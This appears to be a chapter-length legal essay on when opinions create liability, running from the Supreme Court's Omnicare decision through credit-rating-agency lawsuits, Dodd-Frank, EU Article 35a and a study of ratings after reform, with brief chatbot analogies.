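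Pension funds that had bought the stock sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section makes a company liable if its registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or omits a material fact needed to keep the rest from misleading readers. Investors don't have to prove intent to deceive, and the funds expressly said they were not alleging fraud. The trial court dismissed the case because the funds had not alleged that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. The appeals court revived it, reasoning that a mistaken opinion was enough. The Supreme Court thought both courts had used the wrong test.

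Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, distinguished "the coffee is hot," which expresses certainty, from "I think the coffee is hot," which does not. If a chief executive says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, and a competitor has released a sharper one, she has made a false statement of fact even if she didn't know about it. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, and she does believe it, her statement is true. The words "I believe" therefore protect a speaker more here than "in my opinion" did in *Milkovich*.

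They don't make the speaker immune, though. The Court identified three ways in which an opinion can still create liability:

1. **The speaker doesn't hold it.** Every statement of opinion affirms one fact, which is that the speaker believes it. If the executive knows that her televisions rank second, "I believe they're the best" is false.
2. **It contains a false supporting fact.** The executive might say that she believes her televisions are the best "because we use a patented technology" that competitors can't get. If the company doesn't use that technology, the sentence is false even if her belief is sincere.
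3. **It leaves out facts about its basis.** A reader may take an opinion to say something about how the speaker formed it. If the truth is different and the speaker doesn't disclose it, the opinion misleads.

The Court's main example of a misleading omission was a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Investors know that legal opinions can be wrong, but they expect one in a formal filing to rest on a real legal inquiry rather than intuition. They would also have cause to complain if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite, or if the company knew that the federal government disagreed.

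Kagan's opinion limited claims about omissions in several ways. A company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, the company can leave out the doubt, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. Judges must read the company's opinion together with the hedges and disclaimers around it, and consider the customs of the industry. Investors must identify particular facts about what the company did or didn't investigate, or what it knew, rather than just allege that it lacked "reasonable grounds".

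The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. The funds' best allegation was that one of the company's lawyers had warned of a "heightened risk" in a particular contract. The lower court had to consider how expert that lawyer was, what other legal information Omnicare had, and whether the filing's caveats gave investors fair warning.

### "I believe this bond is safe"

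Suppose a financial adviser tells a client "I believe this bond is safe" without having done any analysis. The client invests $50,000 and the issuer defaults. Section 11 wouldn't apply, because it covers registration statements. But the Court noted that much of the common law of misrepresentation follows the same principles, so the client's lawyer could build a case in the same three ways.

The lawyer would first ask whether the adviser believed what he said. The adviser misdescribed his own state of mind if he privately thought the issuer was shaky, or if he had no view and was reading from a sales script, but not if he sincerely had a good feeling about the bond. Belief is hard to prove for a human adviser, and harder for a chatbot.

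The adviser's sentence contains no false supporting facts. If he had added "because the issuer holds two years of interest payments in cash" when it held only two months' worth, the client could base a claim on that error.

The client's best argument is that the adviser never said he hadn't looked at the issuer's accounts or anyone else's analysis of them. People who consult a financial adviser expect him to have done at least one of these, and the adviser let the client assume he had. He could have avoided the problem by saying "I haven't looked into this one, but I believe it's safe". A careful adviser whose analysis proved wrong would have a good defence.

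### Does this turn every poor opinion into fraud?

Omnicare warned that liability would be unpredictable and possibly "massive" if courts could examine the basis for an opinion. Nearly every opinion that turns out badly looks under-researched afterwards, so investors would always have something to allege.

The pension funds did not have to prove fraud, because Section 11 imposes liability even for innocent mistakes, though only on companies that sell securities to the public and others involved in the offering. Common-law fraud depends much more on the speaker's state of mind. Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation* reprints a Nebraska judgment that discusses *Derry v. Peek*, the leading English case, decided in 1889. Directors of a tramway company had wrongly told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The House of Lords took the view that the directors had honestly believed this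 without any reasonable ground, and held that they had not committed deceit.

Fraud does cover someone who speaks as if he has knowledge while aware that he lacks it. As the treatise quoted in that judgment explains, he deceives his listener about the extent of his information. An adviser who knows that his client expects an analysis, and knows that he hasn't done one, could be liable on this basis. An adviser who honestly thinks a glance at the bond's name is enough has probably been negligent rather than fraudulent.

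Justice Scalia raised a better objection in his separate opinion in *Omnicare*. He accepted that an expert's opinion implies an adequate investigation. But in his view, people who consult an expert also rely on the expert's judgment of how much work the question needs, so the opinion implies only that the expert thought the work sufficient. Under the majority's test, investors could always argue afterwards that an investigation the expert sincerely thought adequate was objectively inadequate. Under Scalia's approach, the adviser who trusts his glance at the bond's name would escape a misrepresentation claim, though he might still face a malpractice claim.

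Scalia's approach protects honest experts from being judged in hindsight, but it gives the most protection to those with the lowest standards. Kagan replied that a company knows things about its own business that investors can't find out, so they can more reasonably assume that its opinions have a proper basis. She also pointed out that section 11 doesn't require intent. Justice Thomas thought the Court shouldn't have addressed omissions at all, because the lower courts had not considered them.

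Omnicare also argued that companies would stop offering useful opinions. The Court doubted this because sellers have strong reasons to talk about what they sell, and it knew of no evidence that similar common-law rules had silenced merchants. The Court added that a company can protect itself if it will "divulge an opinion's basis, or else make clear the real tentativeness of its belief." Scalia objected that "in my estimation" already shows tentativeness, and asked whether speakers would now have to say "In my highly tentative estimation".

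A probability is a less awkward way to show tentativeness, but the Court also observed that a more specific opinion suggests the speaker has done more research. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" sounds as if someone has counted them, unlike "I believe we have enough." As in defamation, a bare "70%" can also suggest research, so a chatbot that has seen only two online reviews of a roofer should mention that.

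## Credit ratings as opinions: where the defence succeeded and failed

A credit rating is a short judgment about someone else's finances, and the people who rely on it usually can't check it, which makes ratings a hard test for the rules on opinion. Borrowers have sued because their ratings were too low. Investors have sued because the ratings on what they bought were too high, and one county that went bankrupt sued over its own rating for the same reason.

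The agencies' defence had three premises:

1. A rating predicts whether a borrower will pay.
2. Nobody can show that a prediction is false when the forecaster makes it.
3. An agency publishes its predictions to the world, as a newspaper does, so the First Amendment protects its honest mistakes.

If ratings are predictions and predictions can't be false, the plaintiff has no false statement to sue over. The agencies' fallback argument is that they are like newspapers. Under that argument, an agency would be liable for a false rating only if the plaintiff proved actual malice, which requires more than carelessness.

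When an agency issues a "AAA" rating, it tells investors that its analysts believe the grade and did the work behind it, even if the rating itself is a prediction about the borrower. The Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare* that both are claims about the present. The results in the ratings cases depended largely on how much attention judges paid to those claims.

### Lawsuits by borrowers

In October 1993 a Colorado school district sold new bonds to refinance some of its debt. It had hired two other agencies to rate them, and had neither paid Moody's nor given it current financial information. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's published an article that called the outlook for the district's debt "negative" because of "ongoing financial pressures", due partly to the state's past underfunding of schools and to a constitutional amendment that required voters to approve certain tax increases.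 Dow Jones repeated the phrase within minutes. Orders stopped, several buyers cancelled, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate, which it said cost $769,000. The district accused Moody's of punishing it for hiring competitors.

The school district lost in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* (1999). Judge Henry of the Tenth Circuit reasoned that two analysts could look at the same facts and disagree about whether the district was creditworthy. One might worry about the tax limits while the other took comfort from rising property values. The district hadn't disputed the two reasons Moody's gave, and it couldn't name any other false fact that the article implied. Moody's alleged grudge against the district made no difference, because the First Amendment protects an opinion even when the speaker publishes it from a bad motive.

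The district had a better argument, which concerned fair basis. It alleged that the latest information it had sent Moody's was more than a year old, and that readers would assume the article rested on a current analysis. Henry quickly rejected this argument because the district had not claimed that the two stated reasons were out of date. But he also warned that the word "opinion" would not protect every rating. Moody's sells its opinions "much as a title attorney would sell a title opinion", he wrote, and an agency should not escape liability for an opinion with materially false components. Moody's had welcomed the trial court's earlier dismissal of the case. Its president, William Dwyer, told Education Week (1996) that "our livelihood depends upon such [First Amendment] protection".

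Unlike the school district, the software company Compuware had paid Moody's for its rating, at a cost of $225,000 in 2000. In 2002 Moody's cut the rating by two levels, to junk. Compuware found this absurd, since it owed nothing on its credit line and had $270 million in cash. Moody's was concerned about the future, because Compuware's revenues were falling and it had just sued IBM, even though more than 80% of its software revenue came from IBM-related products.

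In *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc.* (2007), Judge Batchelder of the Sixth Circuit gave the rating agencies their clearest victory. She called a Moody's rating "a predictive opinion" that depends on a subjective weighing of complex factors, and found nothing in it provably false. Compuware also had no evidence of actual malice. Moody's had asked the company about the IBM lawsuit and received a one-paragraph reply containing almost no facts. It had also sent Compuware a draft of the report, and the only factual correction the company requested was to remove the word "Tivoli" from IBM's name.

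Compuware also sued for breach of contract, arguing that it had paid for a competent analysis and not received one, and it wanted its fee back. Batchelder required proof of actual malice for this claim too. She reasoned that Moody's had promised only to publish a rating and that Compuware's real complaint was about its reputation. She limited the ruling to contracts like this one. If Moody's had expressly promised a particular result and broken that promise, Compuware could presumably have sued without proving actual malice. Judge Rogers agreed with her on defamation but dissented on the contract claim. He thought that rules designed to limit government regulation of speech should not apply to a contract between two companies.

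Rogers seems right about this. Under the majority's rule, a customer who pays $225,000 for an expert analysis and receives a careless one has no remedy unless the agency knew the result was false or seriously doubted it, and few people would accept that rule for a surveyor.

The only precedent the majority could cite for extending actual malice to contracts was *County of Orange v. McGraw Hill Companies, Inc* (1999), and the majority misreported its facts. Batchelder wrote that S&P had called the county's finances "fundamentally unsound", but the county's complaint was that S&P had called them sound. The error matters because Batchelder relied on the idea that Compuware was suing over harm to its reputation. She suspected that Compuware would not have complained about a careless but glowing rating, which is what Orange County was complaining about.

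### Orange County and the analysts' notes

Robert Citron, the treasurer of Orange County, California, used borrowed money and exotic securities to bet public funds that interest rates would stay low. S&P gave its top rating to all the short-term debt the county issued in 1993 and 1994. Rates rose, and the county filed what was then the largest municipal bankruptcy in history. It sued S&P for breach of contract and professional negligence, arguing that it would have stopped borrowing if the ratings had been honest.

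Judge Taylor accepted the newspaper comparison. The county's debt was a matter of public concern, either side was free to publicise the rating, and S&P had not signed away its constitutional protection. The county therefore had to prove actual malice even though it had hired S&P.

S&P also argued that its ratings were opinions that nobody could prove false. Taylor rejected this, as he had in earlier rulings in the case, and looked instead at what the analysts knew. In 1993 they were not "totally comfortable" with Citron's strategy, but the county had a good record of repaying its debts and the strategy was still earning high returns. Taylor concluded that no reasonable jury could find recklessness on that evidence and dismissed the claims about the 1993 ratings.

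By 1994 the evidence was much worse for S&P. Its analysts' handwritten notes from a conference call on May 9 recorded paper losses of about $1 billion and the possibility of "disaster" if interest rates kept rising. The county also had evidence that S&P had encouraged other investors to leave their money in Citron's pool, and an analyst had told a newspaper that the county's credit rating was still "very high and very strong". Taylor thought a jury could infer that S&P was protecting ratings it no longer believed. S&P pointed out that county officials had lied to it, that Moody's had also rated the debt highly, and that the county eventually repaid what it owed, but Taylor did not dismiss the 1994 claims.

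People often count *County of Orange* as a win for the agencies. It was one financially, but as a precedent on opinion it went against them, because Taylor treated a top rating as something an agency could know to be false. The county had sought $3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999), and it told the appeals court that losing the 1993 claims "dramatically reduces the county's damages". Its lawyer, J. Michael Hennigan, later told Friedman, in *Investors test liability of rating agencies*, that he had collected about a billion dollars from everyone else but "only a pittance" from the agencies.

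### The Ohio pension funds

After the 2008 crisis, most plaintiffs were investors alleging misrepresentation rather than harm to their reputations. Five Ohio public pension funds bought 308 mortgage-backed securities between 2005 and 2008, all rated AAA or equivalent, and estimated their losses at $457 million. They alleged that the agencies helped banks design the securities, preferred older and more forgiving models, and adjusted results by hand when the models didn't justify the grade the bank wanted.

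In *Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's Financial Services* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Ohio pension funds against credit rating agencies. Judge Gibbons held that the agencies owed the funds no duty of care. Ohio law recognises such a duty only to a limited class of people whom the speaker means to inform, and any investor could have bought 254 of the 308 securities. The other 54 were open only to large institutions, but there were thousands of those, too many to be a limited class. She compared the funds with newspaper readers, who can't sue a paper for careless reporting that loses them money.

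Gibbons also held that ratings were not actionable misrepresentations, relying on the "predictive opinion" passage from *Compuware*. That reliance was questionable because *Compuware* applied the *Milkovich* test for defamation. Misrepresentation law has its own exceptions for experts and better-informed speakers, which Gibbons's opinion did not analyse.

She did allow one exception, for ratings that the agency itself doesn't believe, because issuing one misstates a present fact, namely the agency's own belief. But the Ohio funds had taken their allegations from press coverage and public reports about the industry, and had not connected any of them to a particular rating. A court can't infer from general criticism of an agency's business that its analysts disbelieved 308 ratings. A claim about one security, supported by a few damaging emails about it, might have done better.

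### Fitch and the journalist's privilege

A dispute over documents had raised doubts years earlier about comparing rating agencies to newspapers. A Hawaiian savings bank had put about $83 million into securities that the broker PaineWebber designed for it, and the bank's regulator then ruled the purchase illegal. The bank sued PaineWebber and demanded Fitch's records of its dealings with the broker. Fitch refused, relying on a New York law that lets professional journalists keep their unpublished material out of court. S&P and Moody's filed briefs supporting Fitch.

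Other judges had granted S&P the journalist's privilege, partly because it rated nearly all public debt whether or not the issuer had hired it. In *In Re Fitch, Inc* (2003), the Second Circuit found that Fitch, unlike a newspaper, covered its paying clients rather than whatever it considered newsworthy. One of Fitch's managers could not recall the firm ever rating a transaction without a fee.

Emails in the court file showed a Fitch employee suggesting changes to a deal's structure and telling PaineWebber what figures it needed to get particular ratings. The Second Circuit saw nothing necessarily improper in this, but noted that reporters don't usually help plan the events they cover. It held that Fitch could not claim the journalist's privilege for this information and left open whether a rating agency ever could.

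The Fitch ruling did not settle much. A year later, Feikens (2004), an earlier decision in *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc*, found the Fitch case "clearly distinguishable" and treated Moody's as a journalist. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told the House Financial Services Committee that free speech law generally protects speakers equally, so courts need not decide who counts as "the media". On that view, an agency that did not qualify as a journalist could still be entitled to the actual malice standard. It is more useful to ask whom the agency was speaking to than whether it was a journalist.

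### Ratings for a select group

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other institutions had bought notes from Cheyne, a structured investment vehicle. These vehicles sold short-term debt, used the money to buy longer-term assets that paid more interest, and kept the difference. They had to keep borrowing to repay earlier lenders. Cheyne's notes had top ratings until August 2007, and the vehicle collapsed soon afterwards.

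In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank et al v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2009), Judge Shira Scheindlin of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York accepted that the First Amendment ordinarily protects ratings unless there is actual malice, because ratings are matters of public concern. But as Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* explains, she held that this protection did not extend to ratings the agencies had given to a select group of investors. She let the fraud claims against the agencies go ahead and dismissed the others, some of which the investors could amend.

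In 2012, after reviewing the evidence, Scheindlin also rejected the argument that ratings are mere predictions. She wrote that an agency issuing a rating is telling investors that it has analysed data and reached "a fact-based conclusion as to creditworthiness". If the agency did not believe that conclusion, investors could sue it for fraud, and she let those claims proceed towards trial. The case settled on April 26, 2013, two weeks before trial, according to Robbins Geller, the investors' law firm.

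CalPERS, the largest state pension fund in the United States, had also bought about $1.3 billion of notes from Cheyne and two similar vehicles, and lost hundreds of millions. It accused the agencies only of carelessness, not of lying. S&P and Moody's tried to end the case early under a California statute against meritless lawsuits over speech. In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014), the California Court of Appeal therefore had to decide only whether CalPERS had enough evidence to continue.

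The court began with the usual rule that predictions are not actionable, then applied an exception from the case about the man who tested soil for house builders. Under that exception, California law can treat a deliberate professional judgment by someone with superior knowledge as a statement of fact. The agencies had that knowledge. The vehicles' holdings were secret, and a former Moody's officer testified that even Moody's staff shared the information only as needed. A former S&P director testified that the agencies set the requirements for what the vehicles could hold and how much capital they needed.

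S&P and Moody's replied that a rating still concerns the future, but the court thought that it also described the product's present condition. The agencies kept monitoring the investment vehicles after the sale, typically for a "surveillance fee", and withdrew ratings that no longer fitted. This continued monitoring makes it hard to describe a rating as only a forecast made on the day of issue.

CalPERS also had evidence that the ratings lacked a reasonable basis. Ann Rutledge, a structured finance expert who had worked at Moody's, identified the main flaw. The agencies had foreseen that a market panic might stop the vehicles from borrowing, but assumed they could then raise cash by selling their assets. In a panic, buyers for those assets would disappear too, and according to Rutledge, the agencies had no evidence or logic for assuming otherwise. The agencies also had a financial motive.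 CalPERS alleged that they earned roughly $300,000 to $1 million for rating such a vehicle, against about $50,000 for a municipal bond of similar size, and that they often received their full fee only if the deal went ahead.

The agencies had published extensive disclaimers. Moody's, for example, told users of its subscription website that they "should not rely on any credit rating" in making an investment decision. The California Court of Appeal was not persuaded, because the disclaimers did not address the allegation that the agencies had no reasonable basis for the ratings. The court also had evidence that investors had little choice but to rely on them. CalPERS did not know about the purchases when its outside managers made them. Its rules allowed the managers to buy only notes with a minimum rating, and one manager's compliance process blocked purchases of notes without it. Raymond McDaniel,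 the head of Moody's, had told Congress that investors in structured products did not have enough information to do their own analysis.

The California judges and the Sixth Circuit disagreed about whether rating agencies owed a duty to much the same kind of investor. Gibbons thought that thousands of qualified institutions were too many to count as a limited class. The California judges thought the class was narrow enough because federal law defined its members and the agencies knew those investors would read the ratings. California's approach makes more sense for ratings like these, because an agency that helps design a product for a defined group of buyers should expect those buyers to rely on its rating.

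The court did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the ratings. The answer depended on how public they were, and the agencies had posted some of them on free websites. The court also ruled that a 2006 federal law, which stops states from regulating the substance of ratings, does not bar negligence suits. S&P and Moody's settled with CalPERS before trial, S&P for $125 million in 2015 and Moody's for $130 million in 2016.

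### Promises of objectivity

In February 2013 the US Justice Department sued S&P and its parent company, McGraw-Hill, taking a different approach to avoiding the opinion defence. It focused on S&P's public statements about how it produced ratings. S&P had repeatedly promised that its ratings were objective, independent and uninfluenced by its business interests, and the government alleged that these promises were false.

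S&P answered that the promises were puffery, but in *United States v. McGraw-Hill* (July 2013), Judge David Carter refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He found the promises specific enough to be false. He also noted that if, as S&P's argument implied, no investor believed that S&P was objective, it was unclear what value its ratings had.

The puffery argument is also hard to reconcile with the newspaper comparison. In the Jefferson County appeal, Moody's had defended its protected status partly by citing the "proven objectivity" of its opinions. The industry would struggle to argue in one court that the public depends on its independent judgment and in another that nobody takes its claims of independence seriously.

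The puffery defence had succeeded elsewhere, however. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a Florida pension fund's suit against McGraw-Hill because it considered S&P's statements about its integrity and objectivity too general to support a claim. The fund's later *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2015) cited Carter's ruling and alleged that S&P had advertised its criteria as "non-negotiable, predetermined, and publicly available" while applying secret ones, and a promise to follow published criteria is much easier to test than one of integrity.

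S&P settled with the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia in February 2015 for $1.375 billion. It did not admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged in a signed statement of facts that its business relationships with issuers had affected decisions about when to test and introduce updated rating models. Managers had also complained that the company was slow to downgrade failing securities because it feared losing business.

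Moody's reached a similar settlement in January 2017, paying nearly $864 million to the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that it had rated some structured securities by more lenient standards than those it had published, without telling the public. Like S&P, it did not have to concede that any rating was false. Both companies' acknowledgments concerned how they produced the ratings, and the opinion defence is least convincing on that subject.

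### The Australian councils

An Australian court gave the fullest answer to the opinion defence, after a trial that examined the rating itself. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO created the Rembrandt notes, a type of security called a constant proportion debt obligation. The notes paid high interest, funded by bets that companies in two large credit indices would stay creditworthy. These bets could total up to 15 times the money invested. If they lost money, the notes' formula increased them to recover the loss. If the fund behind the notes fell to about a tenth of its starting value, it closed and paid out whatever was left.

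S&P rated the notes AAA. Local Government Financial Services, which advised councils in New South Wales, bought them and sold many to the councils. In 2008, as the financial crisis deepened, the notes hit the closing threshold and the councils lost about 90% of their money. They sued the adviser, the bank and S&P.

In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court found that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes a AAA rating. The notes were very sensitive to volatility in the price of insuring companies against default. S&P had used a volatility figure of 15% from ABN AMRO, which was paying for the rating, instead of calculating its own. Real volatility had been much higher.

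S&P argued that the rating was only its opinion. Jagot agreed that it was an opinion but still held S&P liable. She reasoned that an investor would take "AAA" to mean that S&P believed the notes had an extremely strong capacity to pay, had reasonable grounds for that opinion, and had used reasonable care in forming it. The claims about grounds and care were false when S&P published the rating, so S&P had engaged in misleading conduct under Australian statute, as well as being negligent.

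Jagot read the AAA rating as an assurance of reasonable care, so a court can judge it without waiting to see what happens to the notes. This removes the difficulty about predictions. An agency could owe nothing when a security it rated AAA failed, provided it had done careful work. If it had guessed, it would have misled investors even if the notes had paid in full, though the investors would then have no loss to claim. This standard is stricter for the speaker than the one in *Omnicare*, which required investors to identify particular facts that the company had left out.

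S&P appealed. It had no contract with the councils and didn't know who they were when it published the rating, and it argued that a duty to such investors would expose it to unlimited claims. In *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), the Full Federal Court rejected the appeal on this point. S&P knew that ABN AMRO wanted the rating to sell the notes, and that investors would rely on it. Total losses could not exceed the value of the notes. The councils also could not realistically protect themselves, because they couldn't reproduce the modelling behind the rating.

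S&P's disclaimers didn't protect it from liability either. S&P had told readers that a rating was not a recommendation to buy and that investors should make their own assessment. The councils had assessed for themselves whether a AAA investment at that interest rate suited them. They relied on S&P only for the judgment that the notes deserved AAA, which was what S&P was selling.

An American court could not simply copy this result, because Australia has no equivalent of the actual malice rule for ratings. But the reasoning about what an expert's opinion implies doesn't depend on that difference, and the California court reasoned in much the same way in the CalPERS case.

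### What decided the cases

Audience size had the most consistent effect. Wide publication helped the agencies because it made their ratings matters of public concern and made their readers too numerous for an agency to owe any one of them a duty. A small audience weakened both arguments, so an agency was, somewhat perversely, safest when its mistake reached the most people. Courts also disagree about what counts as small. The U.S. Supreme Court once denied special protection to a credit report that went to five subscribers, while the judges in the CalPERS and Ohio cases drew opposite conclusions about thousands of institutions. A chatbot's answer about Calder & Pike, the roofer, goes to one property manager, unlike a newspaper article, but the company behind the chatbot may be giving similar answers to millions of people.

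A plaintiff's payment for a rating was not enough to make the agency liable. Moody's won against both the school district, which had paid it nothing, and Compuware, which had paid it $225,000. Fees hurt an agency's defence more when they depended on the deal closing, because that could explain why an expert would accept a bad assumption.

The agencies' defence was weaker when they had helped design the product they rated. This role undermined Fitch's claim to be a journalist, and in the CalPERS case it showed that the agencies knew things about the product that investors could not find out. The Ohio funds made similar allegations, but Gibbons held that helping a bank structure a security did not create a relationship with its buyers.

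A rating agency's internal doubts mattered most where the plaintiff had to prove fraud or actual malice. They were the only reason Orange County's 1994 claims survived when its 1993 claims failed, even though the agency, treasurer and top rating were the same. The doubts also had to concern the particular rating, a requirement the Ohio funds did not meet. Negligence claims did not require proof of doubts, so the plaintiffs in the case over the Rembrandt notes had to show only that S&P's analysts had accepted the bank's number without checking it.

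Disclaimers helped the agencies least. A general warning that ratings are opinions, or that investors should do their own research, did not decide any of these cases in an agency's favour. A specific warning might have. If S&P had written "ABN AMRO supplied the volatility figure and we have not checked it" beside the AAA rating, the councils could hardly have claimed that S&P had promised them careful work, but they probably wouldn't have bought the notes.

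## How rating agencies responded when liability was raised

Judges in the ratings cases mostly applied law that predated the 2008 crisis. Congress changed some of that law in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, and the European Union created a right to sue rating agencies in 2013. If the opinion defence had let agencies be careless, weakening it should have improved their work. The best-known study of the American reform found that ratings became harsher but no more accurate, though its design does not rule out other explanations.

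### What Dodd-Frank changed

Congress declared in the Act that rating is a fundamentally commercial activity and that agencies should face the same standards of liability as auditors, securities analysts and investment bankers. This in effect rejected the agencies' comparison of themselves with newspapers.

Section 933 helps investors who sue for securities fraud. Since 1995, federal law has required these investors to start with specific facts that strongly suggest the defendant lied or was reckless. They generally can't demand internal documents until a judge decides those facts are sufficient. *Credit Rating Agency Reform* (Guo, 2016) describes how these rules hurt Lloyds Bank when it sued Moody's over notes from a company called National Century. An Ohio court suggested that Lloyds should have identified the particular documents that had alerted Moody's to the trouble, but Lloyds did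 not yet have the right to see Moody's files.

Under section 933, investors can bring a case by alleging facts suggesting that the agency "knowingly or recklessly failed" to investigate the security reasonably or to verify facts with independent sources. An agency whose analysts sincerely believed a AAA grade was right could therefore still face trial if they knew they hadn't done these checks. The section also removed ratings from a legal safe harbour for forward-looking statements, so agencies lost one of the benefits of calling a rating a prediction.

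Section 939G repealed the SEC's Rule 436(g), which had let issuers include credit ratings in their registration statements without making the rating agencies experts. Companies file these statements before selling securities to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act, the provision at issue in *Omnicare*, makes experts liable for false statements in the parts they prepared or certified, unless they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for what they wrote. Experts must consent before an issuer uses their work this way. After the repeal, an agency that consented to the use of its rating would take on much the same liability as an auditor.

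### The July 2010 refusal

The repeal took effect on July 22, 2010. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, refused to consent and withdrew their ratings from public offering documents. Ordinary corporate borrowers could leave the ratings out. But sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans such as mortgages or car loans, needed ratings to close their deals, and SEC regulations required the prospectus to disclose any rating a sale depended on. Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(g) Repeal* cites Barclays analysts who explained that leaving the rating out could expose the issuer and its underwriter to liability.

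Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, was about to sell $1.08 billion of securities backed by car loans. Its sale and another issuer's stalled on July 21, 2010, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. The next day, Cross, the head of the SEC's corporation finance division, announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010) that issuers could omit ratings for six months. That night her staff sent Ford a no-action letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement, and the sale went ahead before the end of the month. Investors could still learn the expected ratings from Ford Credit's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2010), a document separate from the main prospectus.

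The agencies were still refusing in November. The SEC's *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2010) acknowledged that without more relief nobody could sell registered asset-backed securities, and extended the promise "pending further notice".

An issuer that puts a credit rating in its registration statement still appears to need the rating agency's consent. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes an exception for ratings information that relates only to the issuer's own disclosures. Issuers of asset-backed securities also still appear able to omit the required ratings disclosure without objection from SEC staff. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to end this arrangement. The SEC's *Concept Release* (2025) invited comments on the same regulations, but about data on individual mortgages and the definition of an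 asset-backed security.

The agencies kept rating these securities and collecting fees, refusing only to let the ratings appear where they would be liable as experts. The episode is better evidence of their bargaining power than of flaws in their work. Four agencies refused together, the deals couldn't close without them, and the SEC gave way within a day. An agency that had investigated reasonably would have had a defence, but a court would judge what was "reasonable" after the securities had failed. Because the fee for a rating is tiny compared with the value of the securities, even a careful agency might have refused to take that risk.

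### How often investors used the new rights

Guo found that in the five years after Dodd-Frank, no complaint against a rating agency had relied on section 933's new pleading standard, and only one had mentioned the duty to verify facts. Investors relied almost entirely on other claims, such as common-law fraud. Meanwhile, the agencies had added to their codes of conduct general assurances that they investigate and verify what they rate. Guo argues that this boilerplate made the new standard much less useful to investors. The standard may also be harder to meet than the one federal courts in New York already applied, which sometimes let investors proceed by alleging that an agency had access to information contradicting its rating.

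Under the European rule, a rating agency's liability doesn't depend on whether a rating is fact or opinion. *Article 35a Civil liability*, published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, lets an investor or issuer claim damages if an agency broke one of a list of regulatory rules, intentionally or with gross negligence, and the breach affected the rating. The rules include a duty to use rigorous methods. Agencies can't disclaim this liability altogether, and can limit it only in ways that are reasonable, proportionate and allowed by national law.

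Article 35a also lets borrowers sue over ratings that are too low, unless their own misleading information caused the breach. In principle, an agency therefore can't avoid liability by rating pessimistically. But investors have to show that they reasonably relied on the rating, and both investors and borrowers have to produce detailed evidence of the breach, much of which the agency may hold.

Verheij (2021), in *Credit rating agency liability in Europe*, reports that investors and issuers had brought few proceedings under Article 35a and concludes that it had added little in practice. Verheij attributes this to the burden of proof, the article's narrow scope and its reliance on national law to define even basic terms such as "gross negligence". Article 35a covers only agencies registered in the EU, while much of the industry operates from the United States. A Düsseldorf court narrowed the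 article further in 2018 by holding that it did not cover investors' claims over ratings of a company, as opposed to ratings of a particular bond.

Investors did better under older German law. Allen & Overy's *First German decision holding credit rating agency liable to investors* (2020) describes how a Berlin court awarded damages over a bond that an agency had rated A, although it rated the company behind the bond only CCC. The bond's only security was a ship, which the agency had valued higher than the company's own accounts did. Because the bond predated the European rules, the court applied a doctrine that treats some experts as if they had a contract with the people relying on them, and ordinary negligence was enough to make the agency liable. The agency appealed the decision.

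### Did ratings get better?

An agency facing more liability can reduce its legal risk by grading everything slightly lower, without doing the extra research that supporters of Dodd-Frank expected to produce better ratings. Investors have a reason to sue when a highly rated bond defaults, but not when a poorly rated one pays in full, and American borrowers who complained about harsh ratings, such as Compuware and the Colorado school district, had lost in court. Investors who suspect an agency of lowering its grades for this reason will react less to its downgrades, since they can't tell which ones reflect bad news and which ones protect the agency.

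Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) tested these two predictions in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*. They collected 26,625 rating announcements on US corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012, leaving out financial companies. Of these, 18,606 came before the Act and 8,019 after it. They estimated how ratings had changed for companies with similar debts, earnings, size and share price volatility.

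They also compared industries by Fitch's market share. Where Fitch's share was small, Moody's and S&P faced less competition and had more future profit to lose if their reputations suffered. If the agencies were protecting their reputations, the effect should be largest in those industries.

| After Dodd-Frank | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a rating below investment grade | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
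| Odds of a "false warning" | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price around a downgrade | 0.65%, down from 1.02% | 0.40%, down from 1.49% |
| Average fall in share price around a downgrade | 1.25%, down from 2.46% | smaller by 2.98 percentage points |

The 1.19 and 1.84 figures multiply odds, not probabilities, so an increase of 1.19 times turns a 50% chance into about 54%. The 1.84 figure corresponds to a rise of about 14 percentage points in the chance of a false warning for an average rating. Markets reacted to upgrades much as before.

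The raw averages moved the other way because companies were recovering from the recession. The average rating rose from BB+ to BBB-, and false warnings fell from 45% of announcements to 39%. The finding that ratings improved less than the companies' finances justified therefore depends on how well the model estimates the rating each company deserved.

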